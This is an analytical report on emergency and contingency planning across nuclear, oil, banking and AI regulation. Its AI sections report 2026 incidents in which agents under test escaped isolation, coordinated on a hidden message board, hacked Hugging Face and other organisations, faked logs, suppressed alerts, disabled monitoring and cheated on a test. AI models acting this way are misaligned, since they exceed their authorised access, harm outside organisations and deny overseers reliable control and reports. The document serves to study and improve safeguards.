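In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Nearby counties had plans to evacuate the area within five miles of the plant. During the crisis, officials asked them to prepare to evacuate everyone within ten miles and then twenty, an area 16 times as large as their plans covered. The governor advised only pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, but roughly 140,000 people left the region.

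In 1980, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted rules that barred it from licensing a reactor to operate unless it found "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in an emergency. The rules also established two planning zones around each plant. Within about 10 miles, where the main concern is exposure to a radioactive cloud, authorities must be ready to evacuate people or tell them to stay indoors. Within about 50 miles, they must be ready to keep people from consuming contaminated food and water.

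Under these rules, a plant must be able to alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. Plant staff and local authorities practise together, normally every two years, while federal evaluators watch. If the NRC finds a serious weakness in a plan and nobody corrects it within four months, the agency can order the reactor to shut down.

No accident at an American reactor has since required a general evacuation, so the evidence that these plans work comes mainly from drills. But after an explosion at a chemical plant in Taft, Louisiana, in 1982, local officials used the plan for a nearby reactor to evacuate about 17,000 people.

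The rules had their most dramatic effect at Shoreham, on Long Island in New York. The Long Island Lighting Company had nearly finished a reactor there when, in 1983, Suffolk County concluded that residents could not evacuate safely and refused to take part in planning. People living east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to leave the island. The Three Mile Island accident also suggested that many people outside the official zone would drive away too and block the roads.

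The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would do jobs normally done by the police, such as directing traffic. It held an exercise in 1986, but an NRC licensing board later found fundamental flaws. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could assume local officials would do their best in a real emergency, even if they refused to plan for one. The NRC granted Shoreham a full operating licence in April 1989. By then the company had agreed to close the plant and sell it to the state for one dollar. The plant had cost more than $5 billion and never entered commercial service.

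People can reasonably disagree about whether this was a success. The law prevented a company from relying on an evacuation plan that the local police would not carry out, but it also gave opponents a way to block the plant, and some of them might have rejected even an excellent plan. If a plan depends on other people's cooperation, it makes sense to ask for their agreement before spending billions of dollars.

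### The wave at Fukushima

Japan also had detailed rules for nuclear emergencies, but since 1992 it had left measures against the most severe accidents largely voluntary for power companies. The operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), originally planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, then raised this to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. The main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake sent a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres over the site, flooding the emergency generators and electrical equipment needed to cool the reactors, three of which melted down.

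In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used a government body's assessment of earthquake risk to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions and asked a professional society to study the method, but did not build new defences in the meantime. They reported the calculation to the regulator only four days before the earthquake. Further north, another company's plant at Onagawa faced a wave of about 13 metres. Its builders had placed it almost 15 metres above sea level, and it shut down safely.

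The evacuation also extended beyond the area authorities had prepared for, which reached 8 to 10 kilometres from the plant. They first told people within 2 kilometres to leave, and less than 22 hours later extended the order to 20 kilometres, an area 100 times as large. Officials had to abandon the emergency centre meant for managing the response because it was 5 kilometres from the plant and had no filters to keep out radioactive dust. Annual drills had not prepared them for an earthquake that damaged roads and telephone lines during a reactor accident. At least 60 hospital patients died in connection with the evacuation that month.

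In 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident "man-made" and blamed the close relationship between the power companies and their regulator, which belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan replaced the regulator with a more independent authority, which made measures against severe accidents compulsory and extended the main emergency planning area to about 30 kilometres around each plant.

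### Living wills for banks

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the global financial crisis, requires the largest banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills. Each plan must explain how the bank could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. Governments had previously rescued several banks partly because nobody knew how to let them fail without harming everyone else.

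The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can jointly reject a bank's plan as "not credible". A bank that doesn't correct its plan may have to hold more capital or limit its growth, and after two more years the regulators can order it to sell parts of its business. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. By December, all but Wells Fargo had corrected the faults. The regulators barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies until it submitted an acceptable plan the following year.

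This is the result one would hope for from a law that requires plans, because the banks had to correct faults before a crisis. But none of the eight has failed since, so the final versions of their plans are untested.

The American banks that failed in 2023 were smaller. In 2018 Congress had raised the general threshold for living wills from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion. A separate FDIC rule still required the bank to file a plan for winding itself up, but it had filed its first only in December 2022. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, for a total of about four fifths of its deposits. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March. Two days later the government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those above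 the insurance limit. Shareholders lost their money, but the government had again felt it needed to improvise protection for a bank's customers.

The same month, Switzerland decided against using the full resolution plan that its authorities had spent years developing for Credit Suisse, a global bank. The Swiss regulator considered the plan ready to use, but the government instead arranged for the rival bank UBS to take over Credit Suisse, with large public guarantees. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter said that winding up the bank under the plan was legally possible but would have caused considerable economic damage. Politicians may be too afraid to use even a well-written plan if nobody has tried it on a bank of that size.

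In 2024 the FDIC strengthened its planning rule for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, which could no longer plan on finding a buyer over the weekend after they failed. In 2025, under new leadership, the FDIC waived some of the requirements. The Coast Guard's reviewers had noticed the same pattern with oil spills, where interest in planning rose after a disaster and then quickly faded.

### What separated working plans from paper ones

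A regulator seems to need the power to reject a plan, but that power isn't enough. HSE, the NRC and the banking regulators all used it to make companies change something. BP's regulator could also have refused approval, but it had no calculation to check and apparently didn't notice the walruses in the plan. A regulator therefore also needs staff who understand the engineering and have enough time to read. It helps if the regulator has no interest in letting the activity go ahead, but it's easy to overstate how much. Cullen did not find that Britain's energy department had put oil production before safety, but the department's inspections still missed the weaknesses on Piper Alpha.

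The worst plans relied on figures that suited the people who supplied them. TEPCO chose the tsunami height it planned for, BP's estimate of its skimming capacity came from a formula, and BAE Systems decided how to present unfinished work on the Nimrod. An outsider could have tested each figure at modest expense. For example, a regulator could have sent a few skimmers to sea for a day and measured how much oil they collected from a small controlled spill.

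Drills are useful when they can reveal failures that embarrass the people taking part. Evaluators at Shoreham found serious problems because the exercise let them see the plan in use. In Japan, by contrast, officials rehearsed an accident they already knew how to handle. The Swiss case suggests that even a good drill can't show whether a minister will carry out the plan when the economy is at stake.

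Consequences also matter most before an accident. Occidental's fine did not lead it to repair its permit-to-work system properly. Losing permission to operate is much more expensive than a fine. A platform that produces 100,000 barrels a day loses $7 million in revenue for each day it is closed, if oil sells for $70 a barrel. This gives a company a good reason to finish its safety case, but also to hide anything that might delay acceptance. The regulator therefore needs its own inspectors as well as the power to close the platform.

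Another difference is who wrote the plan. A consulting firm wrote BP's plan, a manufacturer wrote the Nimrod's safety case for the people who flew it, and Shoreham's owner wrote instructions for work that the police refused to do. A plan seems more likely to work if the people who must carry it out helped write it and can object to it.

These conclusions come from a biased sample, because inquiries usually follow disasters. People rarely write a long report about a plan that contained a small fire. The cases are therefore better evidence of how plans fail than of how often they do.

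### How far does the comparison reach?

Older industries have records that AI lacks. Acheampong and colleagues could look for a trend because British installations had 4,294 recorded leaks between 1992 and 2012, or about 215 a year. A 40% fall from 215 is very unlikely to be chance. If an AI regulator received ten serious reports one year and six a few years later, that would also be a 40% fall, but it could easily be chance. The regulator might need decades to learn whether its planning rules worked, during which the models would change completely.

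Reactors and oil platforms also stay in one place. The NRC can draw a ten-mile circle around a nuclear plant, count the people inside it and estimate how long they would take to evacuate. An AI developer could do the same for a data centre, but not for a model that has copied itself to rented computers in several countries. A capable model might also read the emergency plan and change its behaviour in response, which oil and seawater cannot do.

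Banks are a closer match in some ways, because a bank run spreads through networks within hours and across borders, and the people involved react to what they expect the authorities to do. But the FDIC has far more practice than any AI regulator could have, since more than 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2014. Even with that practice, it needed emergency measures when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

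The lessons about regulators probably transfer to AI better than the lessons about equipment. AI companies have the same reasons as oil companies to choose convenient figures, and officials who lack expertise will find it just as hard to question those figures. The American state laws on AI require a document, as HSE does, but don't give regulators HSE's power to refuse it. This evidence suggests that some of the resulting frameworks will be fantasy documents.

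Legislators wrote most of the rules described here after disasters exposed weaknesses in earlier ones. The *Exxon Valdez* led to the Oil Pollution Act, Piper Alpha to offshore safety cases, and Three Mile Island to the evacuation zones. This way of learning allows serious harm to happen first, and it would be impossible after a takeover.

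## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about existing plans?

In 2026, AI models under test repeatedly got into computers they had no permission to use. Their developers already had safety frameworks, so the plans can be compared with what happened, as official inquiries did for oil spills and reactor accidents. But most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### The attack on Hugging Face

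In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) were supposed to work separately and without internet access. On 12 May one of them left a note for the others on a shared internal service, which agents gradually turned into a message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both problems in late May, but the managers who later had to respond did not learn how serious the problems were.

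On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it stopped working. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed the gap they had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. They did not yet understand that agents were cooperating, and OpenAI resumed its tests of the models' hacking skills. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again.

From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for help with their test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board, about 700 joined the attack, and some faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July. By then, agents also had full control of one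 of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day.

The agents weren't trying to take over anything for its own sake. About 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board during the attack were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that OpenAI's models had never solved. Most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but carried on because they misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the others.

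### Who knew, and when?

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to the Anadolu news agency. Google's and Meta's models were involved in further cases during tests by an outside partner. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California's attorney general claims that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites that month, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

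The delays varied widely:

| What happened | Date | When the developer knew | Who learned of it, and when | Delay after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations | From April | By 30 July | The public, 30 July | At least 91 days for the earliest |
| An OpenAI agent reached the internet during training | 26 May | An internal team noticed in late May | The public, 26 August | 92 days |
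| OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | The Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face and the public, 21 July | 10 days |
| An OpenAI agent escaped isolation and used an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | The public, by 25 September | At most 5 days |

Outsiders discovered at least one other case. Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company had not disclosed.

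### Deadlines that start at discovery

The Medicare case shows how little a short reporting deadline can achieve if it starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI learned of the access at some point in August, so between 44 and 74 of the 84 days had passed before such a deadline could begin. The company then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government. If the American state laws had applied, OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline whatever the exact date, though it might have met California's 15-day one. Even if it had reported the access immediately, the government would still have waited more than six weeks. The report would also have gone to an American state office, which would have done little to help the Australian health service.

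By the same standard, OpenAI did well in the Hugging Face case, since it went public a day after making the connection. But one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May. A 15-day period starting on 26 May would have ended on 10 June, a month before the attack. The deadline therefore depends on whether a company "discovers" an incident when one team sees part of it or when someone in charge understands it. The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois makes the second reading harder to defend.

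Deadlines of this kind also give companies a reason not to look for incidents, because a company that finds none has nothing to report. OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity that summer and found more incidents, but another company could have skipped the review.

### Did anyone file a report under SB 53?

OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack to California, according to the state. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this was because nobody had died or been injured and because the models had escaped during a safety evaluation.

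The second reason is debatable. SB 53's rule on deceptive models exempts only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not the faking of logs. Snow spoke more than two weeks before outside investigators published their findings about the logs, so a prosecutor might now see the case differently. The prosecutor would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

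Nobody outside the government can easily check whether a company has reported other incidents, because the reports are exempt from public records laws. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to cover incidents during training and evaluation, which would include most of those in the table (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

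### Had the plans named this kind of failure?

OpenAI's framework had described the danger in general terms. It sets thresholds for models' hacking abilities, and the company had also committed to publishing risk assessments that covered loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claims OpenAI did not publish these assessments for its Astra models and may have broken SB 53.

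In practice, OpenAI had prepared mainly for dangers from models that customers were using. It reduced the safeguards in its hacking tests to find out what the models could do. It had software that read the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of this software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT can make models over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in this test. Both figures are the company's own, and it calculated them after it knew what to look for. If they are even roughly right, OpenAI already had useful precautions but had not applied them where the danger was greatest.

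OpenAI also had an incident response plan. Staff opened a security incident on 5 July, but they dealt with a broken service and missed the agents behind it. This was a failure of verification and escalation. After 19 July the company stopped the tests, locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed other training. It then rewrote parts of the plan, including the rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. A contingency plan should have settled these points beforehand.

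Under one of the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An early test of the new safeguards came on 20 September, when an agent escaped isolation during a training run. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. Detection had improved a great deal since June, but containment still depended on people.

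Another weakness of the fix is that a 30-minute rule is useless if no alarm goes off. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Anthropic's cases began with a more ordinary mistake, in which tests that should have been closed gave its models access to real organisations. A framework can describe autonomous hacking in detail without specifying who checks a test's connections before it starts. In the Google and Meta cases, a testing partner ran the test, but the American state laws impose duties on the developer, not its testing partner. A developer's plan would therefore need to state how quickly a partner must report a problem and who on each side can stop the test.

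### Pauses and a shelved model

The best evidence in the companies' favour is that they accepted real delays to their own work. In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the escape on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

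Part of what happened followed an existing plan and worked as an if-then commitment should. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach that threshold, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls.

The pauses after the incidents seem to have been mostly improvised. The companies chose what to stop and for how long, and no regulator had to agree before they restarted. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it resumed its largest run. Astra came with restrictions on hacking, so the timing doesn't show that the release was reckless, but outsiders had little evidence to judge it by beyond the company's own statements.

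On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

### Promises under pressure

Before any of these incidents, Anthropic had weakened its best-known promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included this pledge, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The company's main argument was that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would take the lead and everyone might be less safe. The new policy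 instead requires Anthropic to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

The argument is serious, but almost every company in a race can make it about its rivals. The policy is also weakest when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

The Future of Life Institute rates nine leading developers twice a year in its AI Safety Index. KQED reports that the summer 2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels.

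Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work within weeks of that finding. Events and public pressure seem to have influenced them more than their written promises did. The pauses are an encouraging sign about the people in charge, but a plan shouldn't depend on an incident happening first.

### What California alleges

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He claims that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers the community. Both are general legal claims that could be brought against a company in any industry. No court has ruled on them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

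The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI's timeline supports this claim in part, since agents had already escaped in May. OpenAI says that it had tested the isolation and that agents got through it by using previously unknown flaws. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI could hardly have predicted the exact route, but by July it had good reason to expect that agents would find one.

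The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them, about a third, public. Not all of these were successful attacks, and many may have been trivial. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI did not give his office detailed information about dozens of incidents.

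Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he named. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court might count violations differently. Bonta also wants the company to change how it tests models and to give up any profits from unlawful practices, and these demands matter more than the penalties.

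### How far can these cases be trusted?

None of the incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone. Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed only five of its customers' data sets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. But Hugging Face stopped that attack itself, before OpenAI knew it was happening, and a smaller victim might not have noticed it.

If we treat 80 losses of control without mass harm as independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 4% of such incidents cause mass harm. If the true share were 1%, there would be a 55% chance of at least one such disaster in the next 80 incidents. The incidents were not independent, since many probably involved the same models and the same network, so the lack of mass harm is even weaker evidence of safety. However, OpenAI had switched off safeguards in the hacking tests, and models with their normal controls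 may be much safer.

The sample is also biased toward companies that disclose incidents. OpenAI looks worse than its competitors partly because it has published more, and a company that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or kept quiet. We therefore can't use these cases to rank the companies or to estimate how often models escape. They do show that a large developer with a framework, monitoring software and a response plan could miss an escape for weeks.

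Even the independent evidence has gaps. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. They worked at OpenAI for six days and covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. Their report is therefore much better evidence about the agents than about the company's plan.

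METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and into whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Bonta's lawsuit may produce some answers sooner, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over records on the questions that the investigators agreed not to examine.

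## How can a plan allow for failures it did not foresee?

OpenAI can now add the July attack to its plans, but the next serious failure will probably be different. Engineers and lawmakers have several ways to prepare for failures nobody has foreseen. Most rely on something easier to observe than the failure itself, such as a rise in a model's abilities or silence from the person who should be supervising it.

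### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment needs a measurable sign, a threshold, and an action fixed in advance. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, must have adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create entirely new ways of causing it, must also have them during development. Such commitments don't require anyone to predict how the harm would happen. For example, a company can decide in advance to isolate a model once it becomes good enough at attacking computers, even if the company can't guess which ones it might attack.

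The threshold has to be well below the point of danger. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on a test, and scores rise by 5 points a month. The company tests every two months and needs three months to install safeguards. In the worst case, the score rises 25 points after crossing the threshold before the safeguards are ready, so the threshold should be 35% at most. If automated research doubled the pace, the threshold could be no higher than 10%.

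If-then commitments work badly when the company judges for itself whether the sign has appeared. After the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether the models involved had reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading they had, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer and said it was conducting a review. A commitment should also state what happens while the answer is unclear. OpenAI did better in August, when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model would be Critical.

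Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives a probability of one eighth to the word that actually comes next, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. A developer can calculate it throughout training without knowing which dangerous skills the model might acquire.

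However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity might help regulators decide when to test a model more closely, but a threshold based on it alone would miss a model that became dangerous by reasoning for longer.

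### Permission that runs out

On many trains the driver must keep a pedal or handle in position, and the brakes come on if the driver faints. This is a safe default because the activity stops unless somebody keeps permitting it. An AI developer could likewise give an agent access to the company's code that expires after eight hours unless a named employee renews it, so nobody would have to notice a problem for the access to end.

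Under OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, a training run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI also has a central control that, within 35 seconds of an order, stops research models from producing more output. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds could issue only three more in those 35 seconds, but it could issue 720 before the order if people took two hours to give it. An automatic pause may therefore matter more than a control that acts quickly once ordered.

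The automatic pause still requires an alert, whereas a permission that expires does not. But expiry can fail too, as a similar safeguard did near Waterfall, Australia, in 2003. A train driver had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs kept the safety pedal in position, so the emergency brake did not engage. The train derailed and seven people died. An employee at an AI company might likewise renew every permission each morning without looking, or write a program to do it. The company could require whoever renews a permission to record what the agent did with it the day before. It would also have to prevent the agents from accessing the renewal system.

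### Release in stages

Fortune (2025) describes staged deployment as releasing a model in steps and evaluating it along the way, for example by starting with a small group of internal testers. Suppose a model does something harmful in one out of 10,000 tasks. Employees who gave it 2,000 tasks a day would see the harm about once every five days, and would have a 95% chance of seeing it within 15 days. If the company instead released the model to customers who gave it 10 million tasks a day, the harm would happen about 1,000 times on the first day.

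A plan can allow for unforeseen failures by starting with a trial small enough to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial in which a few staff used a model that OpenAI had trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. It then added a monitor that examines a whole session instead of one action at a time, and restored limited access.

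OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents were still being tested, so they did harm before the first stage of any release. Staging therefore has to begin during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. Frontier models now train without live internet access.

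A small trial cannot reveal very rare failures. If the harm happened once in 10 million tasks, the employees would see it about once in 14 years. A model that behaved safely only until it got wider access would also look safe at every stage before the last. Staging helps only if people can go back a step, as a hospital can if it has kept its old system running.

### Safeguards that fail together

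Developers often combine several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause common to all three. That cause arises 1% of the time and defeats everything at once. Each safeguard also fails for its own reasons about 9% of the time. The chance that all three fail is then approximately

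0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107,

or about 1.1%, which is almost 11 times as high. Adding more safeguards of the same kind hardly helps:

| Number of safeguards | Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0.1% |
| 3 | One tenth | 1.1% |
| 4 | One tenth | 1.0% |
| 3 | One twentieth | 0.6% |

Failures are likely to share causes even when people work separately. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program. Across a million test cases, several versions failed on the same case much more often than chance would explain, partly because different students had made similar mistakes.

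AI safeguards may have more in common with one another than those students did. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. If a company uses copies of one model to write code, review it and watch for misbehaviour, the copies may overlook the same flaw because they learned from the same data. An argument that gets one copy to ignore a rule may well work on the others.

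Monitors built on different models can still fail together. OpenAI points out that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat. If a model stopped doing so, every monitor that relied on reading those intentions would fail at once, whichever company had built it. It therefore makes sense to include a different kind of safeguard, such as a physical gap in the network, which works regardless of what the model writes.

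A company can also check its own records for common causes of failure. If its safeguards are independent, the second should fail in about 10% of the cases where the first fails. With the common cause in the example, it would fail in about 18%. The company would need well over 100 recorded failures to tell these rates apart reliably, so it should record minor failures as well as serious ones.

### Safety cases before training

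Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat a safety case as an argument for deploying a system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) recommends making the argument earlier, by requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

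The documentation would cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how the company isolates the model, and how it monitors the run. According to 卜's article, a second staff member then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If anyone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, the company must begin pausing every affected run.

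The last rule is the most useful one for unforeseen failures. If a safety case assumes that agents can't communicate with one another, the people who write it don't have to imagine every way agents could. Training stops if two agents exchange a message by any route, because the assumption is then false. If OpenAI had applied such a rule in May, the first message board would have been reason enough to pause.

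A safety case can establish that the risk is acceptable if its assumptions hold and its evidence is sound, and it can show which claims that conclusion most depends on. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research will check four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not encourage them to subvert safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if monitors could not have detected them.

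No argument of this kind can show that its list of claims is complete. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, so a developer would need further arguments before using or selling the model. Everyone with a veto works for the company, whereas a separate regulator could reject the safety cases for oil platforms.

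### Trying to break the plan

Long plans are more fragile than they look. If a shutdown plan has 20 steps that must all work, and each independently works 98% of the time, the whole plan works only about 67% of the time. A drill might show which step is likely to fail when rereading the plan will not.

The best drills include events that participants haven't rehearsed. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off the company's servers at random during working hours. Because the engineers don't know which server will be switched off, they have to build a service that can survive the loss of any of them. An AI company could similarly announce halfway through an exercise that the duty manager is unreachable, or that the monitoring screen shows false information.

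OpenAI continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their isolation or contact agents they aren't supposed to. This is a sensible way to look for routes that people haven't thought of. But models may miss the same weaknesses as the people who trained them, so outsiders are still valuable. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, after an 11-day halt. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

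### Rules with a date for revision

Lawmakers can prepare for failures they did not foresee by deciding in advance when a regulator must examine new evidence and reconsider a rule. Scholars call this *planned adaptive regulation*. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years.

This worked fairly well for fine particles, which come from engines, power stations and fires. In 1997, after long-term studies had linked the particles to early deaths, the agency set an annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. As evidence of harm at lower levels accumulated, it reduced the limit to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024.

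The agency failed to meet the same duty for lead. It set a limit of 1.5 micrograms in 1978 and left it unchanged for 30 years, although researchers had found that much smaller amounts of lead harm children's brains. It cut the limit to a tenth of that in 2008, after campaigners sued over the overdue review and a court set a deadline. A revision date is therefore not enough unless somebody can enforce it.

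Five years between reviews would be far too long for AI. A law could require a review every year and after any serious loss of control. It could also set a stricter limit that takes effect automatically if the regulator misses the review date. Companies would then want the review to happen on time. California's Department of Technology already has to advise legislators each year on the definitions in SB 53, but nothing changes unless the legislators act on the advice.

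### Slowing down to learn

People need time to run trials, investigate failures and revise rules, and AI may be advancing too fast for this. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter to the US government, employees of AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of progress deliberately (Fortune, 2026). They asked for those tools but did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

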